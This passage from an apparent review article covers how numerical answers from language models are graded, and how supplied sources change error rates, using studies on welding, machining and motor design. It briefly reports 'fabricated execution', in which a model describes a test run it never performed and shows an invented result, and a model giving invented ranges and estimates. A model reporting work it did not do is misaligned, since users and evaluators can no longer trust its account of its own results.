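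Evaluators can account for abstention without choosing a penalty by reporting the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their work. Evaluators should report these shares separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because abstaining is the correct response to an unanswerable question.

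## Reading numbers and units out of an answer: programs and model judges

Models usually answer in sentences, so before a grader can apply a tolerance, acceptable range or penalty, it has to pick out the final number, read its notation and unit, and decide what it describes. Either a program with fixed rules or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) can do this. Both make mistakes, and those mistakes change the measured rate of numerical hallucination.

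### One answer through a program

Suppose a question asks how fast a 13/64-inch drill should turn to cut at 100 feet per minute. The formula gives 1,880 revolutions per minute (rpm). A model answers: "At 100 feet per minute, a 13/64-inch drill should turn at about 1,900 rpm. Drop to 1,500 if it squeals." The 1,900 rpm figure is about 1% too high, so the answer should pass under a 2% or 5% tolerance.

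The program first has to find the final number. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) tries four rules in order: take the number in a box (a formatting mark that many models put around a final answer), the number after a phrase such as "the answer is", the number at the very end of the text, or, if all of those fail, the last number anywhere. In this example, the last number is 1,500, which is 20% too low, so the program fails a correct answer. The same rule would pass the wrong answer "2,500 rpm, though some people use 1,900".

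The scorer in *EvoSkill* (2026), a system that finds new skills for AI agents, has a different weakness. Unless the reference is a year or mostly text, it ignores numbers from 1900 to 2100 in an answer because they are often years, so it would discard the 1,900.

Evaluators can avoid most of this by asking for the number on a line of its own, but the program still has to be able to read the notation. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave five open models 1,000 problems with a quantity in scientific notation. The program could read "1.494e4" but not "1.494 x 10^4", and the prompt didn't include this requirement. The program passed between 0.5% and 34.7% of each model's answers. When Atta-Duncan rewrote the numbers in a form the program could read, scores rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest score before the change and the highest after it.

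Smaller faults have similar effects. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent from a boxed a², and *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a checker rejected over details as small as the spacing in "f(x)=2x".

The next step is to read the unit. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) points out that many questions don't specify one. If a question asks only "How long will it take?", 180 minutes and 10,800 seconds are the same answer, but a program that can't convert units will mark one of them wrong. Other answers omit the unit. *AutoVerifier* (2026) accepts "6.79" for a torque of 6.79 newton meters because the question asks for newton meters and the answer has only one final number. *AutoVerifier* gives no verdict when an answer has several final numbers.

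A wrong answer can also pass at this step. Mistral Small 4 added up eleven boards of 330 centimeters each and answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 meters. The answer is correctly formatted, and a program as lenient about unit factors as Gull and colleagues' grader could accept it. Of Mistral's 301 errors on problems with converted units, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, so such a program could miss most of them.

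The program then has to match each number to the right quantity. If the question asked for both a speed and a feed, and the model gave the feed first, a program that matches by position would mark both wrong. A program that accepts the reference values anywhere in the text would pass an answer that swapped the two.

The final comparison can also go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. An error of one is harmless in a drill speed but not in a part number.

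Programs are generally much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58%. The rate also depends on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. A hallucination rate measured with such a program is therefore likely to be too high.

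### Running the model's calculation

A grader can avoid extracting answers from prose by having the model submit a program. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with 436 atmospheric science problems from 13 textbooks. The model writes a short Python function that returns each requested value with its unit. The grader runs the function and scores only what it returns.

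Some models also answered the same problems in prose, with each final number and unit in a box. If the code didn't run or the box was missing, the model received the error and could try again, up to five attempts in all. It could not try again if the grader could read the number but the number was wrong.

Code and prose gave similar scores. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6% with code and 95.6% in prose when it had time to reason. DeepSeek V4 Flash, without time to reason, scored 81.7% with code and 83.1% in prose.

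Multiple choice made a much larger difference. On 670 questions from another test, models scored 20 to 39 points higher when they chose from four options than when they had to compute the answer, even after a correction for guessing and with a 20% tolerance for the computed answers. Faulty answer keys explained part of this, but a gap of 12 to 27 points remained without them. Some models calculated a wrong value that wasn't among the options and picked the nearest one.

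Asking for code introduces its own bias, because it also tests whether a model can follow the required format. When Ran and colleagues told the small model Qwen 3.5 9B to return only code, its score fell from 63.4% to 52.7%. It often left out the default input values that the grader needed to run the function. In one example printed in the paper, the formula would have given the correct answer.

Running the code also exposed errors that are easy to miss in prose. One problem asks for three particle diameters, which have to be found by repeated approximation. The reference values are 151.6, 196.4 and 238.1 nanometers. In one set of prose answers, three models stopped after a single pass, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 161.8, 219.7 and 275.9. These values are 7%, 12% and 16% too high, so a 5% tolerance rejects the answer but a 20% tolerance would accept all three. Over all runs, however, models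 passed this problem only slightly more often with code (13 times out of 18) than in prose (12 times).

The advantage was clearer for a problem about the flow of moisture near a cloud droplet, where the answer is negative. Answers kept the minus sign in 14 of 18 code runs but only 6 of 18 prose runs. Models often wrote the formula with its minus sign and then reported only the size of the flow.

In a failure called fabricated execution, a model describes running a program that it never ran. ClimateGPT-70B, a model specialized in climate science, wrote code that returns the correct answer, 0.000005, but then added an invented test session showing a result of 1,500,000. The grader passed the answer because it scored the code, but a grader that read the text could have taken the invented number. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten such cases, all from smaller models. They searched the responses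 only for telltale phrases, so there may be more.

### Alternatives, units and the 5% plateau

For each requested quantity, Ran and colleagues' grader accepts an answer within 5% of any accepted value.

A question has more than one accepted value when textbooks could reasonably differ on a sign or convention. If the reference value is zero, the answer must be within 0.05 of it. A problem passes only if every quantity passes, which is strict when there are many quantities. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of 14 independent quantities right would pass the whole problem only 49% of the time.

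When both the answer and the key state a unit, the grader converts them to a common one. It can handle compound units and scales with different zero points, such as Celsius and kelvin. But a percentage tolerance works badly for temperature. One reference value is 271.9 kelvin, or about −1.3 °C. If the grader compares in kelvin, a 5% tolerance is 13.6 degrees, so any answer from about −15 to 12 °C would pass. If it compares in Celsius, the same 5% would allow an error of less than a tenth of a degree. A fixed tolerance in degrees would avoid this problem.

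For most other quantities, Ran and colleagues argue that scores depend little on the exact tolerance around 5%. They regraded six models' computed answers to the 670 external questions at 10% and 20%. Going from 5% to 20% raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points and didn't change the ranking. On the 480 questions whose answer keys passed their audit, only about 5% to 9% of the answers that failed at 5% would pass at 20%, so most failures were far from the reference.

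This is good evidence that a looser tolerance would change little on these questions. It doesn't show the same for a tighter tolerance, because they tested nothing below 5%. They also didn't repeat the exercise on their own 436 problems. In Tong and colleagues' wireless test, moving from a 0.1% limit to partial credit for errors up to 10% raised GPT-4o's score by 16 points.

### Failing a wrong unit or recording it separately

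An evaluator can fail an answer for a wrong unit, as Tong and colleagues do, or record the unit error separately, as Zheng and colleagues do. Failing the answer suits people who will use the number directly, but it is fair only if the question states the unit or the grader can convert between units.

A separate record helps developers find the cause. It also suits questions that don't specify a unit, where the answer may lack one because of how the question was worded.

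Checking the unit label can miss a unit error. "3630 meters" has the unit the question asked for, so a simple program would record a correct unit and a wrong value. To find the likely cause, the program has to test whether the digits would be right in another unit. Atta-Duncan did something close to this by looking for errors that were exact powers of ten.

If the grader stores the number, the unit and the reason for each failure, readers can calculate the score both ways. Atta-Duncan's program distinguishes answers that ran out of space, had no final line, contained an unreadable number, had a bad unit or gave a wrong value. An answer that the program can't read may still be correct, so it shouldn't count as a hallucination.

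### The case for model judges

Programs are least reliable on answers that contain conditions. "75 feet per minute for soft ordinary 4140, or 90 for the free-machining version" is correct according to the handbook table used earlier, but a program that extracts one number has to ignore half of it. A model judge given the table can check each speed against its condition. It can also tell whether a range is a recommendation or expresses doubt, and accept any of several valid drills for the same hole.

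Model judges also handle varied wording better than programs do. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared the two on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them, while a language model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. The trained model helped most in fields such as physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. Some of Gemini's verdicts may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

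A good model judge can be about as accurate as a program at grading simple numbers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded 95,072 answers to exam questions whose correct answers are whole numbers. Fixed rules could find a final answer in only 74.1% of them, and on those answers the rules and GPT-5 agreed 99.31% of the time. Whole numbers need no tolerance, so these questions are among the easiest numerical questions to grade.

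Evaluators can also have a program score the number and a model judge score the reasoning, as Zheng and colleagues do. Their judge uses eight criteria, including the choice of formula, consistent units and physical plausibility, and they calibrated it against 62 items that people had checked.

### How well judges catch wrong numbers

That division of work relies on the judge to catch errors in the reasoning, and a direct test suggests that some judges don't. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) took 720 solutions to mathematics problems and put a wrong number into an intermediate step of each. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. When the final answer was wrong instead, two judges accepted far fewer solutions, but the third accepted 71%. The judges seem to check mainly whether the final answer agrees with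 the text before it.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge identified the student's main mistake but still gave too many marks.

Model judges can also be inconsistent. *DataClawEval* (2026) compared them with grading scripts on 100 data-engineering tasks. The judges' scores varied between runs, and on a time calculation one judge awarded 291% of the available marks.

The effect of such mistakes on a measured error rate is easy to calculate. If e is the true share of wrong answers, a is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and r is the share of right answers it rejects, then

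measured error rate = e × (1 − a) + (1 − e) × r

Gupta and Joshi report that, on a set of mathematics problems, a program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The table applies those figures to models with different true error rates.

| True error rate | Measured by the program | Measured by the judge |
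|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.2% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| 30% | 37.3% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 41.3% |

When a model is wrong 30% of the time, the judge's estimate of its error rate is close only because the wrong answers it accepts nearly offset the correct answers it rejects. The judge also shrinks the differences between models' error rates by about half. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, most of the measured error rate comes from the judge's own mistakes. A better judge would distort the results less, but wrongly rejected answers, like errors in an answer key, matter more as models improve.

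### Hallucination rates that depend on the judge

Judges disagree even more about whether a source supports an answer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) had three open models judge 916 answers after an automatic system had rewritten the unsupported claims in them. With the same prompt, Qwen 2.5 32B labelled 65.2% of the answers hallucinatory, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 70.5%, and Gemma 2 27B labelled 97.7%.

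All three judges were too strict. They agreed with only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3%, respectively, of the human annotators' "clean" labels on the original answers. Yet all three ranked the unedited answers and the three repair methods in the same order. These judges are old, and the labels cover all kinds of claims, not just numbers, but the result suggests that a judge with inaccurate rates can still be useful for comparisons.

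The scoring rule also penalizes longer answers, because the whole answer counts as hallucinatory if one passage is flagged. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each supported statement, it would label 37% of fully supported nine-statement answers as hallucinatory, and 64% of those with 20 statements.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) studies a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Several models used supplied guideline passages to answer 2,989 questions. A detection model flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 then checked which of them contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims. The lowest hallucination rate measured this way was 0.97%, for one version of Qwen3.5-397B.

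To estimate what the detector had missed, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers from each version and extrapolated the result to the rest. This raised the rate for the same Qwen answers to 96.0%, the highest in the study. Ren discounts the higher figure, explaining that it reflects length because longer answers contain more correct medical detail that isn't in the three supplied passages.

That is reasonable if the aim is to find dangerous advice. But Ren's own definition includes any clinical claim that the passages don't support, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. The lower figure leaves out everything the detector missed. Both figures cover more than numerical claims, and neither measures how often answers are wrong.

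Ren also shows why overall agreement with experts is a poor test of a judge. Five candidate judges graded answers against criteria that physicians had marked as met or not met. Where the physicians agreed with each other, a judge that always answered "met" would have matched them 85.2% of the time, more often than three of the five candidates. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 84.0% of the criteria that physicians marked as met and 67.9% of those they marked as not met. The same model then failed Ren's checks for detecting hallucinations, because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge on the task it will do.

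### What to disclose

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a checker's version and settings, and how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the tested model's own answers. Researchers running a numerical test should also report how they count answers that the program can't read. Suppose a model gives 400 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 50 that the program can't read. Its error rate is 10% if the unreadable answers count only toward the total, 11% if they are left out, and 20% if they count as wrong.

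The table shows what adequate disclosure might look like for a test of drill speeds, with invented figures.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| How the model answers | Free text, with the final number and unit on the last line; one retry if that line is missing |
| Unreadable answers | 12 of 500, reported separately from wrong answers |
| Units | Converted to rpm; a missing unit is accepted because the question asks for rpm; a wrong unit fails and is listed |
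| Comparison | Within 2% of the reference value; every requested quantity must pass |
| Grader | Exact version and settings; for a judge, also the full prompt and the variation over three runs |
| Grader's mistakes | On 200 answers that a machinist also graded, it accepted 3 of 50 wrong ones and rejected 4 of 150 right ones |
| Answer key | Source of each value, accepted alternatives and known corrections |

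Evaluators should also publish the models' full answers and the verdict on each. Others can then regrade the answers under different rules without paying to run the models again, as Ran and colleagues did when they compared tolerances.

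## Whether supplied sources reduce numerical errors in open and closed models

Supplying sources to a model can greatly reduce its numerical errors, but it can also make its answers less accurate. None of the seven models that Hoang and colleagues tested gave a correct drill diameter at baseline, but all seven did when given facts from a machining guide. Lee and colleagues' model, however, gave less accurate answers when it looked up band gaps in a database. To learn which result to expect, and whether open and closed models gain equally, an evaluator has to compare baseline and grounded answers under conditions that differ only in the sources.

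### Setting up a fair comparison

Each model should answer every question both with and without sources, because models can often answer questions meant to require search without searching. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points from searching. MiniMax M2.5 scored much higher without tools but gained only 28.5 points. On its own, the score with search doesn't separate what a model found from what it already knew. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of 480 questions about people's occupations, only ten of the fifteen models had built-in web search, so we don't know how much the other five would have gained from it.

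The instructions also have to match. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), five models attempt each of 26 engineering tasks eight times with web access and eight times without. The budget is the same, and the prompts differ only in a short section on web access. The search tool returns only pages saved by October 1, 2026. In a follow-up, the evaluators told two models to research earlier work before starting, using the web in one set of runs and what they already knew in the other. Without the matching instruction, an improvement that came from being told to prepare might have been attributed to web access.

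Comparisons can exaggerate the benefit of retrieval when the prompts with and without it differ in other ways. In *ManuRAG*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 471 multiple-choice questions on manufacturing. It scored 7.0% with a plain question, 78.6% when told to reason step by step, and 85.2% with basic retrieval. The retrieval prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and specified an answer format, so the fairer comparison is with the 78.6% score, which gives a gain of 6.6 points rather than 78.2. The 7.0% score probably reflects the form of GPT-4o's answers more than its knowledge.

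The answer key should be independent of the supplied documents. Otherwise, a model can score well by copying the documents' mistakes. Li and colleagues took their key from a textbook's official solutions and kept those solutions out of the retrieval system, so the model could not copy the answers from there. However, the textbook it searched still uses the same conventions as the solutions.

The choice of questions also affects how much supplied sources can reduce errors. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed 745 questions that nobody could answer without the source document. That makes sense in a test of industrial knowledge, but a test of retrieval would lose the questions on which retrieval helps most. An evaluator can keep both kinds of question and report the gains separately.

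A comparison also needs a condition in which the model receives the right passage directly. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly at baseline, 60 with search results and 90 with the right passages. Failed searches then account for about 30 of its errors with search results, and it misreads or misuses the passage in another 10. A better search system could prevent most of the 30 search errors, but not the other 10.

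*CORTEX* (2026) uses this design for questions that link two documents. On one type of question, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% without sources and 96.1% with the right documents. Most models scored over 80% when given the right documents but well below that when they had to search for them. Repeated searching usually raised scores, but it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2 points.

Search is especially likely to fail when an answer needs more than one fact. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that searches by meaning were much better at finding one relevant passage than at finding every passage a question needed. For the subtraction question about the Gujarat accounts, a search by meaning did not find every passage needed.

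### Why paired results matter

In the machining test, GPT-4o went from 60 correct answers out of 72 at baseline to 68 with sources. These totals don't show how many individual answers changed, because sources can make wrong answers right and right answers wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these changes "fixes" and "breaks".

McNemar's exact test uses only the answers that changed. If the sources made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. With f fixes, b breaks and n changes in total, where b is smaller than f, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

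p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, b)] ÷ 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table applies the formula to three ways of getting from 60 to 68.

| Fixes | Breaks | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, and the same totals can fall on either side of that threshold. The last row is the extreme case, in which the sources fix all 12 baseline errors and introduce four new ones. New errors also matter to users because the model would have answered those questions correctly without the sources.

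When evaluators test several models, one may appear to improve by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses Holm's method to correct for this. With seven models, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.0071, to be significant. Even eight fixes and no breaks give a p-value of 0.0078, which is slightly too high.

A model's answers can also change between identical runs. In the same mechanics tests, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in a repeat, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. An evaluator comparing a single run with sources to a single run without them would have counted such changes as errors that the sources fixed or introduced. Evaluators should therefore repeat each condition several times.

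A small test can miss a useful gain. If a share d of the answers changes, the smallest gain that counts as significant with n questions is roughly

1.96 × √(d ÷ n)

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) gives figures that fit this formula. When a quarter of the answers change, the smallest significant gain is 9.4 points on 108 questions and 2.2 points on 1,985. An evaluator would still miss a true gain of exactly that size about half the time, and would need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points.

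Comparing open and closed models is harder still, because it compares two gains, each with its own random error. If the changes in the two models' answers are unrelated, detecting a 10-point difference between their gains takes about 400 questions, and few of the technical tests described so far have that many.

Gains in percentage points can mislead when baselines differ. *MatClaw* (2026) asked five models 300 questions about a programming library for materials science. Retrieval raised their scores by 8.7 to 13.4 points. Gemini 3.0 gained the least, rising from 90.0% to 98.7%, but this removed 87% of its errors. Gemini 2.0 started at 76.3%, and from that baseline even a 13.4-point gain would remove only 57% of errors. Evaluators should report both the points gained and the share of errors removed.

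### Welding settings that the papers didn't contain

In *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on a real manufacturing decision. Resistance spot welding joins overlapping metal sheets by pressing them between electrodes and passing a current through them. Too little current or time makes a weak weld, and too much makes molten metal spray out. The weld lobe is the set of current and time combinations that avoids both problems.

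The spot-welding window depends on the metals, coatings, electrodes and machine, so engineers normally find it with trial welds. Yang and colleagues reconstructed eleven windows from four published studies. Seven are for joints between aluminum and steel at different electrode forces, and the other four are for various steels. For retrieval, they used twelve other papers on spot welding and left out the four studies used for the answer key.

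The models were Gemma 12B, a small open model that ran locally, and two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Each received a full description of the welding job and had to recommend one current and one time. Each model did this three times per window, in separate chats, for a total of 33 recommendations in each condition. A recommendation was correct if it fell inside the window.

| Model | Type | Correct at baseline | Correct with retrieval |
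|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | open | 0 of 33 (0%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 9 of 33 (27.3%) | 8 of 33 (24.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 | closed | 9 of 33 (27.3%) | 11 of 33 (33.3%) |

Retrieval raised the total from 18 to 20 correct out of 99, which is no evidence of a benefit. Even if no correct answer became wrong with retrieval, GPT-5.6's two extra successes would give a p-value of 0.5 on McNemar's test. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 33 recommendations, if a quarter of the outcomes changed, a gain would have to reach about 17 percentage points to be significant, and the three attempts at each window are not fully independent.

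Some recommendations were far from the window. For one aluminum-steel joint, baseline GPT-5.6 recommended welding for 900 milliseconds, although the original study had tested only 300 to 500. Gemma tended to choose short times and high currents, while Claude often chose currents that were too low.

Another task measured numerical error directly by having the models predict the strength of aluminum-steel welds made with given settings. A weld had to hold at least 3,000 newtons to pass. Retrieval made the predictions worse for all three models. Gemma's average error rose from 1,142 to 1,428 newtons, Claude's from 600 to 681, and GPT-5.6's from 922 to 963. The retrieved papers probably supplied plausible figures for other metals and machines.

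### What trial welds added

The same models did much better when they could learn from trials. Yang and colleagues built a virtual laboratory from the published data. When a model chose a current and time, the laboratory returned whether the weld was too weak, was acceptable or had sprayed metal. For nine of the windows, it also returned the weld's strength or size. The model then revised its estimate of the window and chose the next trial.

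The score was the interval overlap between the predicted and true ranges of current, averaged over several welding times and all eleven windows.

| Model | No trials | After 30 trials | After 30 trials, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 0.188 | 0.695 | 0.621 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.128 | 0.902 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.179 | 0.821 | 0.859 |

Thirty trials raised every model's overlap by at least 0.5, while adding the papers changed the final result by less than 0.08 in either direction. The papers did help Claude and GPT-5.6 during the first five trials, when the models had little other information.

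Claude did slightly better than two specialized statistical methods, which reached 0.871 and 0.769 after 30 trials. The comparison favors the language models because the statistical methods learned only the type of result, not its strength or size.

Gemma's lower score came partly from how it interpreted its trials. Yang and colleagues gave Gemma's trial records to one of the statistical methods, which reached an overlap of 0.792, compared with Gemma's own 0.695. The same method reached 0.806 with GPT-5.6's records, so the open model had chosen trials that were nearly as useful as GPT-5.6's.

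Given one failed weld to correct, the models did not reliably find settings that worked. Claude succeeded in 48.0% of 660 attempts, Gemma in 25.0% and GPT-5.6 in 15.9%. With retrieval, Claude's success rate was lower, at 42.1%, as was Gemma's, at 21.8%, while GPT-5.6's was higher, at 22.1%.

These trials were simulated without the random variation and electrode wear of real welding. The eleven windows were public, so the models may have seen them in training, but the models' very low overlap before any trials suggests that they didn't remember the windows.

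### A tool that returned its own limits

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, found a clear benefit from a very small addition. Their assistant uses Claude Opus 4.5 to help engineers choose settings for laser powder bed fusion, 3D printing in which a laser melts thin layers of metal powder. The model calls tools that predict the size of the molten metal pool and the amount of spatter. The predictions are valid for laser powers from 160 to 430 watts and speeds from 100 to 1,500 millimeters per second.

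In 50 runs, the user asked about a setting outside these limits. The tool moved the setting to the nearest limit and returned the adjusted figure, but not the full valid range. In 8 of the 50 runs, the model invented a range. One answer gave the power range as "160–240 W", which has the correct lower limit but a made-up upper one. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added the full range to the tool's output and repeated the runs. All 50 answers stated the correct range.

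Eight fixes and no breaks again give a p-value of 0.008. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 50 runs consisted of only ten questions asked five times each. The cause is still fairly clear, since the model had been inventing the figure that the tool left out.

In all 385 runs where a tool returned a spatter value and the answer reported it, the two values also agreed to within 1%. Without tools, and with a neutral prompt, the model gave unsupported predictions or recommendations in 90% of 505 runs, and none of the answers disclosed that no predictive model was available. When the prompt explicitly asked for this disclosure, it appeared in 80% of runs, but in 70% of runs the answer included the disclosure and then gave estimates anyway.

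These results measure whether the supplied sources support the answers. The tools approximate computer simulations of melting metal, and Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani have not yet compared the tools' classifications with printed parts. They also tested only one closed model, so the results can't show whether an open model would copy the range as reliably.

### Whether the material contains the number

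The printing tool returned the exact range the user needed, so the model only had to copy it. The twelve welding papers described other jobs, so the model had to infer a setting from them. Trial welds narrow down the answer directly. If a weld is too weak at 7 kiloamperes and acceptable at 8, the lower current limit for that welding time must be between the two.

Han, Yang and Kang (2026) tested both kinds of question in *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach*, using the same models and the same electric-motor textbook. Of the 90 questions, 30 required a value from a particular worked example in the book. Two open models (gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3 8B) and two closed models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered with and without retrieved passages.

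The four models got between 0% and 13% of the worked-example values right at baseline, and between 43% and 70% with retrieval. In one example, where the textbook's voltage is 241.2, gpt-oss-20b answered 10.5 at baseline and 241.2 with the passage. The gain is unsurprising because nobody could work out such a value without the book, but it shows how much a source helps when it contains the number.

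Another 30 questions required calculations, for which the passages supplied the method. With the passages, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 43% to 77%. The smaller Llama model gained little because it made arithmetic errors even when it had the formula. A source can therefore help without containing the number if it gives the right method and the model can apply it.

The key came from the same textbook that the models searched, so Han and colleagues measured agreement with the book, even on the calculations.

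Li and colleagues found smaller gains on 309 manufacturing calculations. GPT-4o scored 56.2% with step-by-step instructions, 59.5% with basic retrieval and 62.0% with their best system. One version of the system scored only 19.1%. About a third of the passages it retrieved were relevant, compared with over 90% for the best system. But two other versions had equally poor retrieval and still scored over 55%, so irrelevant passages alone don't explain the low score.

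Web search can increase errors when no page contains the answer. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked for population statistics that they had calculated from raw survey data, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The exact figures did not appear in published sources. In a preliminary test of four closed models, the answers with web search beat the baseline answers only 39.8% of the time. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2 on 32 questions, which are too few to be sure that the improvement was real.

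Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that are already accurate, but this is doubtful because Sonnet's median percentage error in their results was larger than GPT-5.2's on the full set of questions. The searches may instead have returned figures for similar but different groups of people.

Having the right document isn't always enough to prevent errors. Gross and Heidrich (2026), in *AAS-RAIL*, had models fill in product records from 200 industrial datasheets, and accepted numbers within 1% of the reference value. The models always had the datasheet, and in one condition they also received short notes on where similar products' datasheets give each value and how to convert or round it. The notes improved accuracy by 30% to 52% in relative terms for both open and closed models. Many of the original errors therefore occurred because the models didn't read the datasheet as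 the manufacturer intended, though some of these errors concerned naming conventions rather than numbers.

### The gap between open and closed models

Closed models usually outscore open models on technical questions answered from memory. In *ORQA*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 62.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at baseline, while the open models scored between 33.9% and 40.8%. Closed models also scored higher on Nusrat's medical physics test, but it didn't include some of the strongest open models.

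The gap between open and closed models can nearly disappear when the answer is in the supplied material. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), models answer questions from supplied passages, and the open Qwen3-235B scored within about a point of GPT-5. In *Enginuity* (2026), models identify the parts in engineering diagrams, and the best open and closed models found the same share. In *EngIntervene* (2026), by contrast, models have to reason about changes to an engineering design, and the best closed model led by almost 15 points.

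| Test | Material supplied | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, welding settings | Papers without the answer | Gemma 12B, 3.0% | GPT-5.6, 33.3% | 30.3 |
| *ORQA*, multiple choice | None | 40.8% | Claude Opus 4.6, 62.4% | 21.6 |
| *EngIntervene*, open-ended tasks | Images | Qwen3.8-27B, 46.6% | Claude Opus 4.7, 61.3% | 14.7 |
| Han and colleagues, worked-example values | Textbook passages | gpt-oss-20b, 67% | 70% | 3 |
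| *LIT-RAGBench*, all questions | The right passages | Qwen3-235B, 85.9% | GPT-5, 87.2% | 1.3 |
| *Enginuity*, parts found | The diagram | Qwen3-VL-32B, 86.5% | Claude Opus 4.7, 86.5% | 0 |

The three small gaps come from tasks in which the model mainly has to find something in the material, and the three large ones from tasks that depend on memory or reasoning. The pattern is plausible, but the tests used different questions, models and scoring, and only two of the six (the welding and motor tests) posed numerical questions to the models both with and without sources.

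*ListQA* (2026) offers a better test of the pattern because it uses the same questions throughout, which ask for lists of facts from Wikipedia. The open Gemma 4 31B scored below the closed GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from memory, but above both when the models received the source page. The amount of text supplied can't explain Gemma's lead, because the closed models received the whole page while the open models had a limit. However, the questions are not technical, and both closed models are small.

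Model size accounts for some of the gaps in the table. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Qwen3-235B scored nearly as well as GPT-5, while small and medium open models scored poorly on the same passages. Gemma 12B's poor welding recommendations may also reflect its size. Gross and Heidrich limited their open models to those that ran fast enough on a single desktop machine, and turned off those models' reasoning mode to save time, so their test compares small open models with large closed ones.

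A model's release date affects its score about as much as retrieval does. On the materials-library questions in *MatClaw*, the baseline score rose from 76.3% for Gemini 2.0, released in February 2025, to 90.0% for Gemini 3.0, released that December. This 14-point gain is slightly larger than any gain from retrieval. A comparison between an open model and a closed one released ten months later could therefore show a large gap unrelated to openness. The newest models without retrieval still scored below older ones with it.

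Some tests give open and closed models different versions of the source. In *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (2026), closed models answered questions about tables in research papers and used their owners' software to read the PDF files. The open models received text that a simple program had extracted. Every closed model beat every open one, and the best open model scored 32.8%. Giving the open models a few retrieved segments instead of the full text lowered their scores to between 19% and 24%. These results reflect the PDF software and the retrieval as much as the models.

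A model may also never open the source. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.1 and a Qwen model had tools for reading the datasheets of electronic components. The Qwen model made no tool calls until the evaluators changed how it had to submit its answer. It then used the datasheets, and all three models were similarly faithful to them. Without a log of the tool calls, an evaluator would have recorded the Qwen model's baseline answers as grounded and probably blamed the model.

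Shared retrieval can also make models look more alike than they are. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models the same search system for the US manual on traffic signs and signals, and they scored between 85.1 and 88.1 out of 100. But 25 of the 100 points measured the search results, which were nearly the same for every model. The study had no baseline condition and ran all twelve models through their owners' services, so the narrow spread is weak evidence about open models.

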